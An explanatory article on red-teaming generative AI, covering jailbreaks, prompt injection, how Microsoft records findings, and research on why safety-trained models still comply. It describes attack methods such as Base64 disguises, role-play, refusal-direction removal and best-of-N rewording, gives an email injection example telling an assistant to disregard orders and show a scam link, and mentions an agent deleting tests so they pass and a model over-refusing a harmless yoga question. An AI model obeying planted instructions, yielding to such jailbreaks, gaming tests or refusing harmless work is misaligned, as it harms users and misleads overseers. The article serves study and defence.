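# Red-teaming generative AI: how systems fail and what human testers contribute

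## What red-teaming a generative AI system involves

Red-teaming a generative AI system means searching for inputs or situations that make the system fail or cause harm. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video. Much of the testing concerns large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and write a reply to whatever a user types (the prompt). A tester might ask a chatbot for help with a crime, get a refusal, and then rephrase the request until one version gets an answer. Another tester might spend an afternoon playing an anxious customer, without trying to trick the chatbot. Both fit the definition in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

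Red-teaming varies widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on programs. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Testers ranged from crowdworkers with no special knowledge to licensed professionals, and targets ranged from plain chat windows to systems that act on a user's behalf. The split between people and programs is weak evidence of how much testing people still do by hand, because it reflects what researchers publish, and companies keep many details of their own testing private.

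### From war games to chatbots

The name comes from military exercises. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government during the Cold War with red for the Soviet Union, and the US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s (Feffer and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Computer security later adopted the idea. The US National Security Agency pioneered red teams in the 1980s to probe the security of classified systems, and the term came to mean skilled people who attack their own organisation's defences, with permission, before real attackers do.

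Red-teaming spread from there to AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that it would benefit AI technologies broadly, and Microsoft set up its AI red team the same year. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), written by members of that team, reports that they began with conventional security holes and inputs that fool classifiers. The meaning of the term widened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2023, the Axios article *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* described AI red-teaming as any programme that lets users look for prompts that produce bad outputs. A US executive order issued that month included "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws to look for, in a definition that Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development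 of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) repeats. The government has since rescinded the order, but the broader usage remains.

People in the field still disagree about what counts as red-teaming. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that participants at its December 2024 workshop generally thought AI red-teaming must involve adversarial methods, while some testers and researchers hold that it need not. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the practice has become too narrow, because military red teams questioned a plan and its assumptions before anyone acted on it, whereas AI companies mostly test a model they have already built. The range of harms considered has grown since 2018, but the part of the project being examined has often narrowed to the model alone.

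### The basic terms

Most chatbots go through safety training, a later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. For instance, a developer might train a model on examples of refusals to give bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to do something its safety training was meant to prevent. For example, a user might get a chatbot to answer a dangerous question it had refused by asking it to reply as a fictional character.

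Prompt injection is an instruction placed in a model's input that diverts the model from its assigned task. For example, a translation tool might receive a passage that includes an instruction to write a poem, and write the poem instead of translating the passage. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red-teaming research, compares this to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters a database command where a program expects ordinary data. The injection is indirect when the instruction is in outside material such as an email or a web page. The attacker is then someone other than the user, and the user may never see the attack.

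In a jailbreak, by contrast, it is normally the user who tries to get around the rules. *AI Agents Under Threat* (2024) distinguishes the two by cause, with prompt injection exploiting a model's failure to tell input from system instructions and a jailbreak exploiting its tendency to be misled by the user. Practitioners sometimes use both terms for the same attack. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack in which the tester writes a harmful request onto a picture. They call it a jailbreak in its title but prompt injection in its technical classification.

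An agent is a model that uses tools to act, for example by running code, browsing the web or sending messages. An agent that books travel could search for flights and pay for one. An agent's failures can therefore include unwanted purchases or deleted files as well as objectionable text.

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what they control and what they want. For an email assistant, one threat model might describe a scammer who can send the user messages but cannot see or change the assistant's settings, and who wants the user to click a link. A separate threat model would cover a disgruntled employee with access to those settings.

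The evaluator, which researchers often call a "judge", is the person, word filter, classifier or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. A crude word filter might look only for apologies and record every reply without one as a successful attack, even if it is gibberish.

The most common number in the field is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the evaluator marks as successful. It is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attempt. Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests, ten times each, and the evaluator marks 50 of the 1,000 replies as harmful. The rate per reply is 5%. If those 50 replies are spread over 40 of the requests, and a request counts as broken once any of its ten tries succeeds, the rate per request is 40%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that published studies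 use the same name for both kinds of figure and for several others, so success rates from different studies may not be comparable.

Automated red-teaming is testing in which a program, usually a language model, writes and refines the attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the typical setup as an attack model, a target model and a judge model. For example, the attack model writes a request, the target replies, the judge scores the reply, and the attack model keeps or changes its approach based on the score.

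Such an attack is adaptive, meaning the attacker revises it in response to how the particular system or defence behaves. People also make adaptive attacks when they read a refusal and try another approach. Revision can matter a good deal. When Feffer and colleagues sent a batch of machine-written attack prompts to their target models unrevised, the prompts failed. The experiment went ahead only after a program had reworked them step by step.

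### Describing a finding

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's team records a finding in five parts: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. Their example is an assistant that summarises a user's emails. Reporting only that "the assistant showed a malicious link" would leave out most of what an engineer needs to know.

The system is the whole model or application under test. Here it is the assistant and the mailbox it reads, because testing the language model alone would miss how the attack arrives. The actor is the person the testers imitate, in this case a scammer who can only send the user an email.

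Under techniques, the scheme separates the broad stage of an attack (a tactic, such as scouting the system), the method (a technique) and the exact steps that reproduce the result (a procedure). The scammer's technique is indirect prompt injection. The procedure begins when the scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction to disregard earlier orders and display a certain link. The user then asks for a summary, and the assistant reads the email and shows the user the link.

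The weakness is whatever makes the attack possible. In this case, language models have difficulty distinguishing their operator's instructions from the material they are processing. The impact is the resulting harm, which depends on where the link leads. Clicking it might hand over private data or install malicious software.

Distinguishing a weakness from its impact helps in choosing a fix. A filter that strips links from summaries would stop this scam, but the assistant would still follow planted instructions, so another email could get it to misreport a bank balance. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a weakness may need several fixes and that one attack may exploit more than one weakness.

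Microsoft's testers imitate both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, and the same scheme covers both. If an office worker asks for a summary and gets one with the wrong deadline, there is still a system, a weakness and an impact, but the only "technique" is normal use. Bullwinkel and colleagues judge that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a user who did nothing to provoke it than when someone has worked to extract it, but they observe that most safety research assumes a hostile user. A team that thinks only about attackers is unlikely to type the ordinary, vague messages that most people send.

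The scheme grew out of a large body of work. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products since 2021. SC Media, in *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, gives the make-up:

| Kind of product | Share of products tested |
|---|---|
| Apps and features | 45% |
| Models | 24% |
| Plugins (add-ons that connect a model to other software) | 16% |
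| Copilots (assistants built into other software) | 15% |

About three-quarters of the products were therefore systems built around a model, which helps explain why the scheme starts from the system. The count covers only one company's products and stops before the agents of 2025 and 2026. It is good evidence of the variety of failures that testers meet, but not of how common each one is across the industry.

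### How red-teaming differs from benchmarking

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs and scoring rules for comparing models. Because every model gets the same inputs, their scores can be ranked. Red-teamers look for failures that existing tests don't cover. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts red-teaming, which it calls "dynamic and adversarial", with benchmarks, which use fixed inputs.

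The distinction is easiest to see in a benchmark made entirely of attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard, to eight models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. They then disguised the same prompts with known jailbreak methods and sent them again. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Because the prompts, the evaluator and the scoring rules stayed the same, the difference of 7.57 percentage points estimates how much the known jailbreaks weaken the models' safeguards.

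That control also limits what the benchmark can test. Its threat model allows the attacker one text message and one reply, with no follow-up, images or tools, and its makers say they do not develop new attacks. Three of the larger models produced fewer unsafe responses to the disguised prompts than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including real robustness, failure to understand the disguised request, and refusal triggered by a prompt that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asks for. A red-teamer who saw this result could change the disguise and try again, whereas researchers using a fixed set of prompts would need to design another study to find the reason.

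Fixed questions also become less useful once they are public, since developers can train a model on them. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret partly for that reason. A benchmark can cover only harms that somebody has already thought of. When a model acquires a new ability, such as being persuasive enough to run a telephone scam, there may be no suitable questions to test it. Bullwinkel and colleagues see defining the new harm and devising ways to probe for it as part of a red team's work. The team's findings can then form the basis of a later benchmark.

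Chouldechova and colleagues point out that automation has blurred the boundary between red-teaming and benchmarking. Using a program to run thousands of stock attacks against a model and report a percentage is very close to benchmarking, even if it is called red-teaming. A sensible way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the results of one attempt can change what the tester tries next.

Neither red-teaming nor benchmarking can certify a system as safe. CSET stresses that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot show that there are none. A good benchmark score covers only the questions in the benchmark.

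### The four tasks of a test

A red-teaming exercise consists of choosing what to test, searching for failures, judging the outputs and acting on the findings. These tasks require different abilities, so a program that is excellent at one may be little help with another.

Testers choose what to test by deciding which harms would matter and who could cause them. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible impact and working backwards to the routes that lead there, taking into account what the system can do and where people will use it. The same language model could help a novelist with dialogue or summarise patients' records, and a mistake does far more harm in the clinic. Some attacks hide a request in an encoding, so there is little point in trying them on a small model that cannot read it.

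Searching for failures means writing inputs, reading the replies and trying again. A person may do this by hand, a program may do it thousands of times, or a person may find a promising attack and have a program produce variations. For the email assistant, testers would vary the position and wording of the planted instruction, and the user's request.

Judging an output can be trivial or very hard. Testers can tell whether the scammer's link appeared in the summary by reading it, but whether a chatbot's reply to a grieving user was harmful depends on who is reading and on what a better reply would have been. Models also give different answers to the same prompt, so testers have to repeat it to find out how often users would see a bad reply.

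The people who act on the findings are usually not the ones who did the red-teaming. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams design the remedies. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and then check that the fix has not caused a new one. They argue that red-teaming is merely performative without this process. Checking the fixes leads to more testing. Microsoft's *3 takeaways from red teaming 100 generative AI products* (2025) describes "break-fix cycles", several rounds of red-teaming, measurement and repair, which the company used on its Phi-3 family of language models. The aim was to make attacks harder, since no number of rounds makes them impossible.

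Such tests uncover five broad types of failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues discuss cases of every type except agent misconduct, in which an agent breaks the rules without being attacked or asked to do anything harmful.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | A model refuses a typed request for help with an illegal act but answers when the request appears as text on an image. |
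| Obedience to planted instructions | An email assistant shows the user a scammer's link because of a hidden line in a message. |
| Software flaws | An outdated video-processing component lets a specially made file reach a company's internal systems. |
| Harm in ordinary use | An image generator draws the boss as a man and the secretary as a woman when the user specified neither. |
| Misconduct by agents | A coding agent with orders to make a program pass its tests deletes the tests. |

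## Why safety-trained models still comply with harmful requests

Harmful compliance is when a model answers a request of a kind it has learned to refuse. It happens partly because of the order in which developers train a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge variety of writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse some of them. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pre-training and leaves most of the earlier learning in place, so a chatbot that declines to explain how to make a poison may still have learned the chemistry.

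Researchers have four main explanations for why refusal fails: conflicting training goals, gaps in what safety training covers, training that affects only the start of a reply, and dependence on a simple internal signal. One jailbreak may involve several of these.

### Competing objectives

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that developers train models towards goals that sometimes conflict. A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. If a harmful request comes with harmless-looking instructions about tone or wording, the model may be unable to refuse without breaking those instructions, and its training has penalised it for ignoring harmless instructions. Once the reply has begun in a cooperative tone, pre-training also favours compliance, because in ordinary writing a refusal seldom follows an enthusiastic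 "yes".

To test whether the conflict mattered, the researchers compared jailbreaks with near-copies that lacked it. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 22% of harmful requests when told to begin enthusiastically, but only 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when told not to use the usual language of refusal, and none when encouraged to use it.

These comparisons were part of a larger experiment on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. One set of 32 requests came from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4 wrote a second set of 317, limited to requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when they were worded plainly. The researchers labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate.

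When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the 32 requests and Claude answered none. The best method against each model, a combination of simpler ones, raised this to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 methods worked on each model. On the larger set, the researchers used only their top three methods, and at least one worked for 96% of requests to GPT-4 and 99% to Claude. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are out of date, but the explanation doesn't depend on those particular models.

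If the explanation is right, a model that follows instructions more faithfully should give an attacker more to exploit. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions, and they suggest that this may also make a model easier to jailbreak. They give no success rates, so this is a practitioner's observation. There is also some evidence from inside models. *SpecCloak* (2026), a study of harmful code generation, cites work by Deng and colleagues on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They found that heads that supported continuing the text competed with heads that supported safe behaviour.

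The theory is weaker at predicting which goal will win. Asking for an enthusiastic opening worked on GPT-4 for about a fifth of requests and never worked on Claude v1.3. Claude also resisted every role-play jailbreak, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. However, it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play form, and other jailbreak methods still worked on it. Any successful jailbreak is also easy to describe afterwards as a case where helpfulness won. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training data or internals, and they acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

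### Mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues also hypothesize that a model's abilities extend to more kinds of input than its safety training does. Pre-training includes so many kinds of text that a model learns to handle formats its safety training did not cover. The model may answer a harmful request in one of those formats because it can understand the request but has never learned to refuse anything like it.

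The clearest example was Base64, an encoding that represents data as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had probably learned it in pre-training, but its safety training is unlikely to have included such unnatural text. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64, and 9% when only the request was. The difference suggests that refusal depends on what the model has begun to write as well as on what it has read.

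*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the hypothesis to combined disguises. A model may resist two disguises separately but fail when they are combined, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. The 2023 results fit this idea. Most of the simple methods worked on well under half of the requests to GPT-4, while the strongest combination worked on nearly all of them.

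Microsoft's findings support the mismatched generalisation hypothesis but also complicate it. In the model that answered harmful requests written on pictures, Bullwinkel and colleagues found the image input much more vulnerable than the text input. They attributed this to insufficient safety training, as the hypothesis would predict.

Refusals can extend beyond the formats that safety training covered. Microsoft carried out the post-training of its Phi-3.5 language models, including safety training, only in English, yet refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

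A possible reason is that models convert different languages into a partly shared internal form. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a different multilingual model, using a simple classifier to guess a prompt's language from the activity in each layer (a stage of processing). The classifier was right 99.6% of the time at the first layer, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% by chance. The middle layers therefore hold much less information about the prompt's language, and the study found the signal for harmful content in those same layers. A refusal learned in English could attach to that shared signal and so work in Dutch. This doesn't always happen, as the same model detected harm across languages but did not refuse consistently across them.

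On this reading, how well safety training works on a format depends both on whether the training included that format and on how closely the format resembles familiar ones inside the model. Writing on a picture may resemble typed text less closely than Spanish resembles English, though Microsoft did not test that explanation. Bullwinkel and colleagues also caution that their result may not hold for languages with less training text. Nobody can yet tell from a model's training data in which formats its safety training will be weak, so testers still have to try them.

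### Why greater ability can open new weaknesses

A model cannot comply with a request that it doesn't understand. When Wei and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo harmful requests encoded in Base64, it answered 3% of them, and 91% of its replies were too confused or off-topic to classify. GPT-4, a more capable model, could read the encoding and answered about a third. GPT-3.5 Turbo's poor grasp of Base64 had protected it, and GPT-4 lost that protection before safety training had replaced it. Bullwinkel and colleagues call small models with this kind of limitation "capability constrained".

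Each new ability also multiplies the ways to make a harmful request. A model that can read pictures, write code and follow long lists of instructions may receive one in any combination of the three. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself and might make it worse if safety training did not broaden at the same pace. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models also tend to know more about cybersecurity and about chemical and biological weapons, so their answers could be more useful to a criminal.

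However, more capable models are not more vulnerable to every attack. One popular role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but 75% of requests to GPT-4. Better understanding can help a model recognize a disguised request, and developers can train against tricks they know about. Because greater ability changes which attacks work, a developer who tests a new model only with attacks that worked on the old one could miss the new weaknesses.

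The same reasoning applies to filters, the separate programs that check a user's message or a model's reply and can block it. A filter that can't decode Base64 will pass a harmful message in Base64 to a model that can. Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Safety training that affects only the first few words

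A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that much of the effect of safety training falls on the first few tokens of a reply. A model that starts with "I cannot" will go on to refuse. If something makes it start differently, safety training has much less influence on the rest of the reply.

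They tested this by comparing small safety-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with their base models. They used a jailbroken model to produce a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. They then gave both the base model and the trained model each request with the first few tokens of its harmful answer, and recorded the probability each model assigned to every possible next token. They repeated this at each position in the answer.

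The difference between two sets of probabilities is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p*(*v*) is the trained model's probability for a token *v* and *q*(*v*) is the base model's, the divergence at a given position is

D = Σ *p*(*v*) × log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two openings are possible, and that the trained model gives the refusal a 95% chance while the base model gives it 10%. The divergence is then about 2.0, using natural logarithms. If, twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the trained model gives a 4% chance of turning back and the base model gives 2%, the divergence is less than 0.01.

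In both model families, Qi and colleagues found that the safety-trained model diverged sharply from one without safety training over the first few tokens, but much less afterwards. Well into a harmful answer, the trained model therefore behaved much like the untrained one.

They also showed that a few opening words can make a model look safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with an apology and the words "but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that refusals tend to continue as refusals, so safety training could succeed on normal tests just by making such openings likely.

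Ordinary training methods encourage a shortcut in which a model learns to refuse only at the start of a reply. People who write example replies for a model to imitate don't normally begin to explain a crime and then refuse. When developers reward or penalise a model's own replies, nearly all of its replies to harmful requests soon start with a refusal, so it gets almost no practice at refusing after it has begun to comply. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening, so training can bring the total close to zero by making only the opening less likely.

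To test whether deeper training would help, the researchers trained Llama 2 further on ordinary harmless examples and on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This raised the divergence at later positions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced harmful replies, as judged by GPT-4.

| What disturbed the start of the reply | Before | After |
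|---|---|---|
| Five tokens of a harmful answer already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changes to the settings for randomly choosing tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| A computer-optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The improvement was greatest for failures that depended most directly on the opening. The optimised strings still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, so shallow training can't fully explain why they work. The theory is also better at explaining why a model fails to recover from a bad start than what caused that start. Some other mechanism must explain why a model begins answering a disguised request on its own.

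The choice of training method can make safety training less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method with one that works in stages, measuring how strongly each suppressed unsafe tokens at each position. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one, on the study's scale. Suppression under the standard method still faded after the opening, so the problem reported in 2024 persisted in ordinary practice.

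### Refusal as a single direction inside the model

A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal.

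They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged its activations for each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a candidate direction:

*r* = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions).

They calculated this at several layers and positions and kept the direction that affected refusal most. They then changed the activations while the model was running. When they removed the component along *r*, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered most of them. When they added *r*, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The experiment worked on 13 open models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (weights), and removing the direction had little effect on most other abilities.

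If refusal depends on activity along a single direction inside the model, any text that weakens that activity should produce compliance, even if the text makes no sense to a human reader. This helps explain why optimised strings of apparent gibberish can get models to comply. Arditi and colleagues found that one such string sharply reduced activity along the refusal direction in a small Qwen model, whereas a random string of the same length did not. The attention heads that contributed most to refusal shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the added string. This experiment covered only one string and one model, and the researchers caution that their broader results may not apply to larger or proprietary models.

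Later work suggests that the "single direction" account of refusal was too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because a model lacks some ability, and found a different direction for each. Adding any of them had much the same effect on behaviour, but removing one left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found whole families of directions able to control refusal. The original finding still matters because a simple change could disable refusal in many models, but it doesn't show that refusal has only one cause.

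Arditi and colleagues also left open what their direction represents. They found it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could be refusal, harmfulness or something else.

### Detecting harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the user's request, the model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

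The researchers then asked models whether a request, such as one about making a cake, could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "no" to "certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "no". For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was low but the harmfulness signal remained high, so the model complied with requests that its activations still marked as harmful.

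In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of jailbreak affect these signals differently in small Llama and Qwen models. Role-play prompts reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, roughly as competing objectives would predict. Disguising a request as computer code reduced both signals, which looks more like mismatched generalisation. Rewording requests reduced the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and the models still answered. This last result is some evidence against the idea that activity along the refusal direction is enough to produce a refusal.

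The signal for harm returned as the models wrote the harmful reply, strongly for role-play and rewording and more weakly for code, but too late to stop it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that models' internal signals of harm became clearer as a harmful reply grew longer. A model that continues a harmful answer may therefore have a usable warning signal that its training has not connected to refusal. Chua and colleagues trained models to connect the two, both before and during a reply, and average attack success fell by more than three-quarters in both main models. This is good evidence that the missing connection contributes to the failures, although the training also included ordinary examples of refusal.

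Developers cannot always detect harmful requests from a model's internal harmfulness signal. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this signal in 15 open models with reworded, persuasive and disguised requests. They confirmed that it was largely separate from the refusal signal, but it became less reliable on the altered requests and caught fewer harmful ones than the model's own refusals did. Zhao and colleagues' monitor, which uses the harmfulness signal, ranked requests less accurately in every model than a basic classifier that uses only words and word pairs.

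A reading taken just before the reply did better, catching 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same rate of false alarms. But that reading closely tracked what the model was about to do, and part of the gain came from refusals that the study's phrase-matching evaluator had missed. Such a monitor is least useful when a model is fully ready to comply, which is when developers most need a warning.

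Safety training changes more than a model's opening words. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified parameters that helped models produce harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. Setting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters to zero sharply reduced harmful compliance. Removing parameters linked to one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced others, such as hate speech. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, and they returned to refusing even when a harmful answer had already begun.

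This clean separation appeared mainly in safety-trained models, so the training had reorganised them internally even though jailbreaks still worked. The change impaired instruction-following the most, and the altered models also refused too often. That fits the idea of competing objectives, since some of the parameters that support harmful compliance also seem to suppress refusal.

### How well current models resist

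The best-protected models are now much harder to jailbreak than those of 2023. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of government testing. Its testers got around the safeguards of every system they examined. However, Computer Weekly reported that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. This is useful evidence of a trend because the same organisation tested each generation.

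More recent tests show large differences between models. In September 2026 the data company Scale AI sent six models 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks, many of which used known methods of persuasion or disguise. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst performer, a model with public weights, gave harmful and usable answers to 44% of the requests, as judged by a language model. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

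The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. For help with chemical weapons, its figures from November 2026 were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Repeated attempts can raise an attacker's overall chance of success.

The research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of a reliable jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300. All four were leading models tested under the same conditions, so general ability alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The effort a company puts into safeguards probably matters a great deal.

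The difference between these figures and the 2023 results doesn't measure improvement, because the studies counted success differently. Wei and colleagues' 100% meant that at least one of 28 methods worked on each request, whereas Scale AI scored each prompt separately and Gray Swan counted single attempts. Low scores can also hide excessive refusal, since a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, therefore introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which measures both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones.

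It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection, including training, safeguards that block content, and monitoring. Tests of a closed product may measure all of these together. A filter that checks replies can make up for shallow training by stopping an answer after the model has begun it, so a product can become safer while the model keeps much the same weakness.

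These blocking filters protect a model only while its developer controls access to it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters, and Arditi and colleagues' experiments suggest that someone with the weights can also remove most of the model's refusals.

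## How failures accumulate over long conversations and repeated attempts

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. An attacker can also reword the request or keep the conversation going, and a popular product answers millions of people a day. Over that many attempts, at least one failure can be nearly certain even when the failure rate for a single attempt looks negligible.

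### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that *n* independent attempts all come to nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of a public competition, reported a success rate of 0.5% for the least vulnerable model. At that rate, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts and a 92% chance in 500. Gray Swan estimated a 1.4% success rate for chemical-weapons jailbreaks of GPT-6.2 Astra, which would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts.

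The formula works only if the attempts are independent. If a model's settings make it always give the same reply to the same prompt, sending that prompt 500 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a figure for many attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, either because the attacker varies the prompt at random or because the target behaves randomly. A company can also limit the number of attempts, for example by suspending an account after a run of refused requests.

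The formula also assumes that every request is equally easy to break. If a model instead fails 1% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half, the average is still 0.5%, but 500 attempts at each request would break nearly all of the weak half and none of the rest. The table compares these two cases with a third in which the rates vary smoothly, with most below the average and a few well above it.

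| How the 0.5% average arises | Broken after 1 attempt | After 100 | After 500 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every request | 0.5% | 39% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| Rates vary smoothly | 0.5% | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| 1% for half, zero for half | 0.5% | 32% | 50% | 50% |

The middle row uses a beta distribution, a standard way to describe unknown probabilities, as does *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). With the values chosen here, the share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts is 199/(199 + *N*), which shrinks much more slowly than in the top row. A developer who knows only the average rate can't tell which row applies.

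The difference matters most to an attacker who wants one particular answer. If 500 users each send one randomly chosen request, each has a 0.5% chance of getting a harmful reply, so the chance that at least one of them does is 92% in all three cases. When weaknesses are uneven, an attacker may be unable to get some information, but the product is no less likely to fail for someone.

### Thousands of attempts at the same request

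In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of 159 harmful requests and sent up to 10,000 variants of each to the leading models of the time. A language model flagged the harmful replies, and people checked every reply it flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording, 41% within 100 variants and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered 89% within 10,000 variants.

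The changes seem to have worked by adding variety, since a variant that succeeded once did so again only about 20% of the time. Over 500 attempts, altering the text prompt succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating it unchanged, depending on the model.

Hughes and colleagues found that success rates roughly followed the formula

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*),

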